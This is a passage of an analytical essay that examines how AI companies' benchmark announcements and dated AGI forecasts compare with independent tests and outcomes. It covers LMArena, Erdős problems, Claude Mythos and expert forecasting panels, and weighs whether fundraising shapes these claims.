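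In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said on 8 April that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had tuned the entry to please human voters. LMArena then added the public version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Part of the tuned version's appeal was presentation. The Decoder reported that it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for things like answer length and formatting.

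Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. He was on bad terms with Meta and starting his own company, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits what LMArena had already found.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 other versions on the site shortly before the launch. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best score, which rewards luck as well as quality. To see how much luck matters, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

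These scores had margins of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of roughly 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, just as the most optimistic of ten honest founders gives too early a date. Singh and colleagues mention much larger gains in their simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these gains depend on a variance Singh's team picked arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in.

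Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the team criticised, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena's criticism of the simulation looks right, and luck on this scale can't explain a drop from 2nd to 32nd. Real differences between versions matter more than luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097.

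| Model and test | Announced | Outside or standard test | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% | Model version, computing power, set of problems |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Tuned version announced, public version tested |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | OpenAI's adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests |

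### How common the gaps are

People remember these cases because the gaps were large, so the cases are a poor guide to the average announcement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, although outsiders could often have run the test themselves.

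Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Across all combinations with more than one reporting party, a broader count, only 7.2% differed by that much. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and the study doesn't report whether developers or outsiders tended to score higher, so it can't show bias in one direction. It does show that developers make their results hard to repeat. In 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had tested, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and outsiders gave only 16.6% of them.

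*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports for 40 models whose weights anyone can download. Only 8 included a third-party test. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their competitors' scores from other reports, so an apparent lead could come from differences in test setup.

There is less evidence that developers report higher scores than outside testers do. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put results from about 40 benchmarks on a common scale and found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report them strategically. But the researchers deliberately favoured models that weren't heavily optimised for one benchmark, which would have removed some of the cases they were looking for.

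### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

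Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

The word "found" was accurate, but "previously unsolved" was not. Carelessness or wishful thinking seems more likely than calculated deception, since Bloom was bound to notice a claim about his own website. The ability was real and useful. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described it more modestly as "deep literature search".

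Less than a year later, AI was solving Erdős problems that were really open. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages long, and other work translated it into 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Lean is a programming language for proofs. Someone writes the theorem in it and justifies every step from definitions and earlier results, and the computer rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. The unit distance proof became so long because it used a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to trust OpenAI, or even understand the proof. People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Lean could also contain a bug, though Epoch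 AI expects false passes to be exceedingly rare.

However, Lean wouldn't have caught the October mistake, because it only checks whether a proof is valid. The solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct, so Lean versions of them would have passed. Only someone who knows the literature can say whether a proof is new.

A valid proof also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their best mathematical results, including which problems they tried and what they spent. Bloom therefore picked 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult, and Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

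Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved five of the problems in total, at a computing cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its original benchmark run. A company could truthfully announce that Astra had solved five important open problems, even though it fails 97% of the time. Results from a single attempt within a fixed budget are a better guide to what a customer can expect, but the five solutions are valuable however many attempts failed.

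### Claude Mythos and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems first. Most outsiders couldn't test the claim, and describing a model as too dangerous to release is also good advertising for it.

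Epoch AI's review in June treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

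Some of the scores in the index came from the companies, including one of the four results that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. Another of the four came from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws therefore has independent support.

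The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. That could explain the increase even if the model is no better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

A fairer comparison would give an older model the same budget and the same code. The closest available test is on curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools, though this might only be because few flaws were left. Other users found that the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws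 were serious, which saves a good deal of human time.

### Speed of correction and the link to funding

Outsiders corrected the Llama 4 ranking within days, and Bloom corrected Weil at once. Correcting the o3 score took about four months because the public couldn't test o3 until OpenAI released it. A company that raises money between the announcement and the release can keep it even if independent tests later produce a lower score, so checking restrains claims about released models much more than claims about internal ones. The tests also stop being useful once models reach the maximum score, which Sarma and colleagues note often happens within two years on leading benchmarks.

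Paying for a test doesn't necessarily buy a favourable result. Epoch AI had taken OpenAI's money and still published the 10%.

None of this shows that companies exaggerate more when they are raising money. Testing that would require announced and independent scores for many models, measured in the same way, along with the dates of each company's funding rounds. Even that might not be enough, because a company that raises money once a year releases every model within about six months of a round, which leaves no period away from fundraising for comparison. Laboratories funded by a parent company would make a better control group. Meta's laboratory is one of these, and it had the largest fall in the table despite having no funding round. Competition for customers, staff and prestige may be enough to inflate a score.

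## Company leaders' dated forecasts and how they turned out

Outsiders took about four months to check OpenAI's announced score for o3. Forecasts take longer to check because their dates must pass first. By December 2026, several of the dates that AI company leaders gave in 2024 and 2025 had passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### Scoring rules

Scoring a forecast requires the speaker's exact words, because headlines tend to drop a "may" or a "could". It also requires the date of the forecast, the event the speaker meant, how likely they thought it was, and the deadline. Knowing what funding the speaker's company was raising at the time helps in judging the effect of fundraising.

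A forecast is "met" if the event happened by the deadline and "met late" if it happened afterwards. It is "missed" if the deadline has passed and the event hasn't happened, and "open" if the deadline hasn't passed. If a forecast can fairly be read in two ways, each reading gets its own verdict, so that a scorer can't pick the reading that gives the verdict they prefer.

Someone who gives an event a 60% chance expects four in ten such forecasts to be wrong, so one failure is weak evidence about their judgement. Forecasters often compare probability forecasts in bits, where one forecaster beats another by one bit if they gave twice as much probability to what happened. But company leaders rarely state a probability, so the scorer has to guess what probability they meant by "I think" or "we expect".

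| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Odds given | What the company was raising | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind: AGI | 2011 | 2028 | 50% | Venture money, as a young startup | Open |
| Anthropic's pitch deck: nobody will catch the companies with the best 2025–26 models | Early 2023 | None | None | Up to $5 billion over two years | Open |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | "Probably" | $12 billion in two rounds that year | Missed |
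| Sam Altman, OpenAI: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | September 2024 | Roughly 2030 to 2032 | "Possible" | $6.6 billion | Open |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | "May" | Up to $40 billion, agreed that spring | Met for programming, missed for most other work |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | "Expect" or "could" | $3.5 billion, just completed | Open |
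| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | "I think" | The same $3.5 billion | Anthropic's code: met late on a broad count. All code: missed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: AGI begins | June 2025 | 2030 | None | Nothing; Google pays | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | "Plausible" | Had just restructured to make raising money easier | Met, by its own measure |

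These are famous forecasts, not a random sample, so the number of hits and misses doesn't measure how accurate company leaders are in general. In every miss, though, the event came late or not at all. A bias towards early dates would produce this pattern, but with so few cases, chance could too.

### Ninety percent of which code?

In a March 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that within twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean all code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, chose the more generous reading, that Amodei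 meant Anthropic's own code.

The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. That month he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Salesforce's CEO, Marc Benioff, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported only the first answer.

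After talking privately with Anthropic employees, Greenblatt estimated the company-wide share at about 50% of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counted scripts that were used once and thrown away.

Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Around the same time, the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, TechSpot reported. According to a footnote in Anthropic's article, its leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code.

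The 80% figure may be too low. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generated. If Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines, ordinary software 9%, and people 9%, Claude's share of the lines written by Claude or people would be 82/91, or about 90%.

For Anthropic's own code, Amodei's forecast came true between the seventh and fourteenth months on a broad count. On the narrower count of merged lines, it had come close by the fourteenth month. Amodei had predicted three to six months, while Greenblatt, writing in October 2025 with more evidence, guessed nine to fifteen.

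It is harder to count the "essentially all" forecast as correct. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny hadn't written any code for more than two months. Cherny runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so his habits are a poor guide to the average engineer's. In May, two months after the deadline, the company-wide figure was still closer to 80% than 100%.

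If Amodei meant all code, his forecast was far off. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said agents wrote about 47% of their code, while they wrote about 38% with some AI help and about 27% by hand. These add up to 112% because people chose ranges, so the true share for agents may be nearer 42%. Only about 22% of developers said agents wrote more than four fifths of their code.

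Large companies often report higher shares of AI-generated code. Google reported 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging such figures, because companies and surveys count different things. One survey counted code that AI had "significantly assisted" as well as code it had generated.

The 90% also does not imply a tenfold gain in output. Greenblatt guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

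Greenblatt also tried to score the forecast in bits. He takes Amodei's words to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. An observer who had put 75% on failure would beat Amodei by

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

Greenblatt thinks he would have won by roughly that much, though this is his own assessment, made afterwards. He objects less to the early date than to Amodei's reluctance to admit that it had passed.

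The fundraising dates are consistent with either a sincere forecast or one meant to attract investors. Anthropic had announced $3.5 billion in funding a week before the interview, so the forecast can't have helped to raise it. But the company's next round, of $13 billion, came in September, just as the forecast was due to come true. Investors in that round could have asked what share of merged code AI had written, a figure the public didn't get until the following year.

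### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a much larger forecast in the same month, in its advice to the White House on AI policy, and worded it in two ways. On its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission (Anthropic, 2025), it anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "Expect" suggests a probability above one half, whereas "could" is compatible with 20%, and the submission also extends the window by most of a year.

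Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI more fully. Besides working for days or weeks at a Nobel Prize winner's level, such a system could use a computer as people do and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A reader could argue for years about whether a given model met this. Greenblatt therefore rewrote it as a list of things the AI could do, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*:

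- carry out all or virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, for any one company in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call Anthropic's forecast false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In November 2025 he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Assuming Anthropic meant about 50%, Greenblatt would score better by log₂(0.94/0.50), or 0.9 bits, if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, and Anthropic would score better by log₂(0.50/0.06), or 3.1 bits, if it does. A miss alone would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic forecasts badly, while a hit would be strong evidence that Greenblatt had misjudged the field.

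Greenblatt wanted to assess the forecast before 2027. Anthropic had given no milestones for 2026 beyond Amodei's remark about code, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it.

| Date | Milestone if powerful AI is to arrive in March 2027 | Evidence published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output; Anthropic thinks the truth is somewhat lower |
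| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, with another copy of Claude as the judge |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | OpenAI's agents could do research tasks of a few days under human direction |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | In September, people at OpenAI still often had to step in during tasks of four to eight hours |

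The early milestones look roughly on time if employees' estimates of their own productivity are accurate, though Anthropic says these tend to be too high. The later milestones look well behind schedule.

Greenblatt also badly underestimated some things. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. In November 2025, he extended METR's trend and projected 16 hours for the end of 2026. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, could already complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tests could measure.

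Greenblatt changed his mind in early 2026 and explained why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). If a computer can easily check the work, an AI can write its own tests, see what fails and keep fixing it until the budget runs out, so mistakes along the way matter much less. He gave his own system two software projects that would each take people several years, and it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. He had expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as other tasks, but he now thought the factor was about 20, and possibly over 100.

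As a result, he roughly doubled his probability that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. He didn't publish a new figure for powerful AI by early 2027, but it must be lower, because his definition of powerful AI includes that automation and the deadline is sooner. He didn't raise the 2028 estimate further because his system was bad at choosing which research ideas to pursue, and spent most of its time on a hard research task making small adjustments.

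By December 2026, AI had clearly met the part of Anthropic's description that called for proving unsolved theorems. It had settled important open problems in mathematics, for example by disproving the unit distance conjecture. It could also write large programs from scratch if their results were easy to check. It only partly met the requirement to work alone for days, because agents still needed people to steer them. It was further behind on office work, where GPT-6 Astra scored below 50% on AutomationBench.

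Claude's research judgement was improving, and it was useful for correcting mistakes, but it was still a poor replacement for a researcher who was doing well. Anthropic took 129 real moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

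The forecast's date has not yet passed. For it to come true on Greenblatt's definition, AI would have to take over nearly all AI research within about seven months. OpenAI's own target for an automated researcher is March 2028. If a laboratory had a much stronger model that it hadn't released, which is possible, outsiders would learn late whether the forecast had come true.

### Musk's date, Altman's agents and OpenAI's intern

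In 2024 Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, said more than once that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That forecast was wrong. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them 20 to 40% faster, a useful gain but much smaller than one would expect from an AI smarter than any engineer. A year later, AI was better than any human at some kinds of mathematics but still not at choosing research projects.

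Altman's forecast is harder to score. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Because of the "may", almost nothing could have proved him wrong. Without it, whether he was right depends on how many agents and companies one requires. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annual rate of over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That seems enough for "the first AI agents" in programming, but nothing comparable happened in most other occupations in 2025.

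OpenAI did better with a target it set in October 2025, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called this "plausible" at the time, according to *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built the intern, which it defined as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff.

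OpenAI set this target, defined it and measured the result, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the company's own metrics. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That doesn't contradict the claim, since interns need help too, but a stricter definition could have led to a different conclusion. The company also acknowledged in the same post that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

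Targets like this are easier to meet than forecasts about the world. OpenAI could move staff and computing power to its intern project, but Amodei had no control over how other companies write their software. Meeting a target is good evidence that a company can plan its own work, but weaker evidence for its AGI date, which depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule.

### The pitch deck

Most of these forecasts came up in interviews and essays, so their link to fundraising is indirect, but Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck was written solely to raise money. TechCrunch obtained it that April, when the company was seeking as much as $5 billion over two years. According to the deck, the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic also promised a model ten times as capable as the best AI then available,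 at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months, and suggested that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

The deck's phrase "ten times as capable" can't be scored because it has no unit. Automation of parts of the economy began in programming, though the deck said only that it "could" happen and gave no date. The claim about catching up gives investors a reason to hurry, because money that arrives in 2027 is too late if the race ends in 2026. That claim can't be tested until the cycles after 2026 have happened, and investors will have paid by then.

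An investor who believed the deck in early 2023 would have backed a company that was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026. A pitch can overstate the urgency and still be excellent investment advice, so investors' returns are a poor test of whether a founder exaggerated.

### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis is a useful comparison because Google pays for his laboratory, so he doesn't need to raise outside money. In June 2025 he said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. In May 2026 he still broadly expected it around 2030 but had begun to think 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. His forecast is roughly three years later than Anthropic's.

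This gap is what one would expect if outside fundraising led company leaders to forecast earlier dates, but there are other possible explanations. Hassabis and Amodei describe different systems, and people who expect AGI soon may be more willing to leave a large company and start their own. Altman's forecast also doesn't fit the pattern. In September 2024 he forecast superintelligence in a "few thousand days", which means March 2030 if he meant two thousand and December 2032 if he meant three thousand. OpenAI was raising billions while Google DeepMind was raising nothing, yet his date is compatible with Hassabis's, since superintelligence should come no earlier than AGI.

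Hassabis's lab has a parent company, but he still has his own motives for saying striking things. He told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", then told Axios that he had chosen such provocative terms partly to make governments and economists prepare.

In 2011, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. DeepMind was then a startup funded by venture capital. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Legg still gave the same odds for the same year. Goertzel's dates, by comparison, slipped by more than a decade. If funding drove Legg's forecast, the forecast should have changed when Google replaced venture investors as DeepMind's source of money.

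Legg's 2011 forecast gave even odds of AGI by 2028, so neither outcome could prove it clearly wrong. It was still quite informative, because many researchers at the time would have found the date absurd. Someone who dismissed it because Legg had a company to finance would have been less prepared for 2026 than someone who took it seriously.

### Public scorecards

Several websites now grade AI predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven predictions in early September 2026. Five had been settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses include Musk's date, Altman's forecast about agents and Amodei's 90% forecast. The hit was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no AI company to finance, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

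Five cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and with one success among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The website also chooses "the loudest public predictions", and bold predictions get more attention than careful ones. OpenAI announced its research intern two days after this edition. If the list had included that target, the success rate would have risen to 33%.

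Another bias arises because the most optimistic forecasts fall due first. Suppose one leader predicts AGI for 2025, another predicts it for 2035, and it arrives in 2030. Both are wrong by five years, but a scorecard published in 2026 would list the optimist's forecast as a miss and the pessimist's as pending. On the Ledger, Hassabis's forecast and Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI was a decade away were both pending, so neither could count against its author.

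Whether a forecast counts as wrong also depends on how it is graded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists and that people should stop training them. The Ledger graded this by whether the number of radiologists fell. The number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that Hinton's career advice was bad but doesn't test whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

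The Ledger has no category for a forecast that came true late, so Amodei's 90% and Musk's date get the same mark. The difference matters to anyone trying to correct a company's next forecast, because they can adjust for a steady delay.

### Do the dates follow the money?

Belsunces Gonçalves asserts in his paper on deep hype that changing AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles" and competitive pressure. He lists dates from Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and elsewhere mentions OpenAI's big financing rounds, including the $40 billion of spring 2025. But he doesn't compare the dates with the rounds or test whether the dates moved before a round. His chronology is also unreliable in places. For example, he says an open letter of 22 March 2023 came six days after a Senate hearing of 16 May.

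Some statements do fit his claim. Altman published his "few thousand days" forecast nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. xAI raised money twice in the year when Musk repeatedly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the following year.

But forecasts have the same problem as model releases, because the companies raise money so often that almost any date would be close to a funding round. Anthropic announced rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, so every day between the first and the last was within about three months of a round.

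Anthropic's record doesn't support the stronger claim that leaders give earlier dates when they need money and later ones when they don't. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in March 2025 the company gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027. Its valuation tripled to $183 billion over the next six months, but co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view.

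In August 2025, Altman called AGI an unhelpful term while OpenAI was negotiating a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion. He was playing down the company's main promise during the negotiations, which counts against the theory that he adjusted his language to suit investors. The theory could still hold if he thought investors had grown tired of that promise.

People without shares to sell changed their dates too. Greenblatt nearly doubled his odds for 2028 in early 2026, shortly before Hassabis said 2029 was possible. Better coding agents explain both changes more simply than a funding round does. The AI Futures Project, a group of independent forecasters, noted that some company researchers they respected gave the same early dates in private as in public. Someone only performing for investors would have less reason to do that.

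The leaders' forecasts could still be biased. A founder might always give dates that are three years too early, either because optimists start companies or because the company always needs money. Comparing dates from before and after each funding round would not detect a constant bias like this. Estimating it would require comparing founders with similar experts who have no stake.

Even the narrower test of timing needs better data than anyone has published. Researchers would have to collect every dated statement a leader made over several years, including those no newspaper quoted, and grade how early a date each one gave without knowing when the company was raising money. Anthropic's record for 2026 would be especially useful. It filed confidential papers for its share offering on 1 June, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, and sold the shares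 in November. In those months its leaders had more to gain from giving an early date than ever before, but their lawyers were also advising them to say less.

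## Forecasts by people with less at stake

Measuring a constant bias in the dates founders predict for AGI requires forecasts from people who follow the same field but gain less from being believed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has been collecting forecasts from such people since 2025.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by making very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments on world politics. The experts take the work fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert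 AI Panel* (2025).

In 2025 the experts expected much less from AI than the leaders of AI companies did. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive before January 2029, and Dario Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% the existing trend implied.

The panel's industry members did not forecast faster progress than its professors, which is evidence against the idea that working for an AI company makes people optimistic. The institute compared the expert groups in 408 ways and found statistically significant differences in 32, where chance alone would produce about 20. No group consistently forecast faster progress than the others.

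This is evidence against a simple link between employer and forecast, but it isn't very strong. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had given the fastest forecasts of all, about a third of the other 56 members would still have given forecasts faster than the industry median, instead of half, and a survey of this size might not detect that difference. LEAP also publishes the medians of groups, so no member's answer will impress an investor the way a chief executive's forecast will.

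### Vote shares reported as probabilities

One of the panel's most quoted results needed a correction. LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. LEAP asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance experts gave of that scenario happening.

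A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Imagine an expert who sees a 10% chance of plainly rapid progress, in which case 90% of panelists would choose "rapid". Otherwise the picture will be mixed, and 15% will choose it anyway. The share this expert expects is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%.

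A reader of the original report would have taken this for a 23% chance, more than twice what the expert believed.

A LEAP author replied that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate answers, even though nobody can settle the question objectively. They defended calling the results probabilities but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had gone further, rewording the result as a share of panelists.

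The post also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, such as AI that could handle half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected less had no slower option, which may have pulled their other answers upwards. The LEAP author answered that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Later evidence on programming supports that answer, since by May 2026 METR had found a model that could complete 16-hour tasks half the time. But the scenario also included robots that unload dishwashers, which METR's finding doesn't cover.

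### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI itself in April and May 2026. Members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Asking for a probability avoids most of the trouble. The definition is strict enough that falling short in one occupation would delay AGI. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

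In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance, with 2050 as the middle date if it happens. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI will eventually be built. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI is built at all gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s, about three decades after Altman's date.

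Other outsiders' forecasts are much closer to those of the company leaders. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collectively gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the difference among outsiders' forecasts, but people with no stake clearly still disagree.

LEAP's members have also moved towards the leaders' views. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

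### Researchers and earlier predictions

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. The researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which roughly agrees with LEAP. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a survey one year earlier had given 2060. The estimate for full automation of labor moved by 48 years between the two surveys. The researchers' finances can't have changed much in that time, but AI systems did, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys. A median that can move this far in a year is a poor guide to the decade in which AGI will arrive, even if the respondents are honest.

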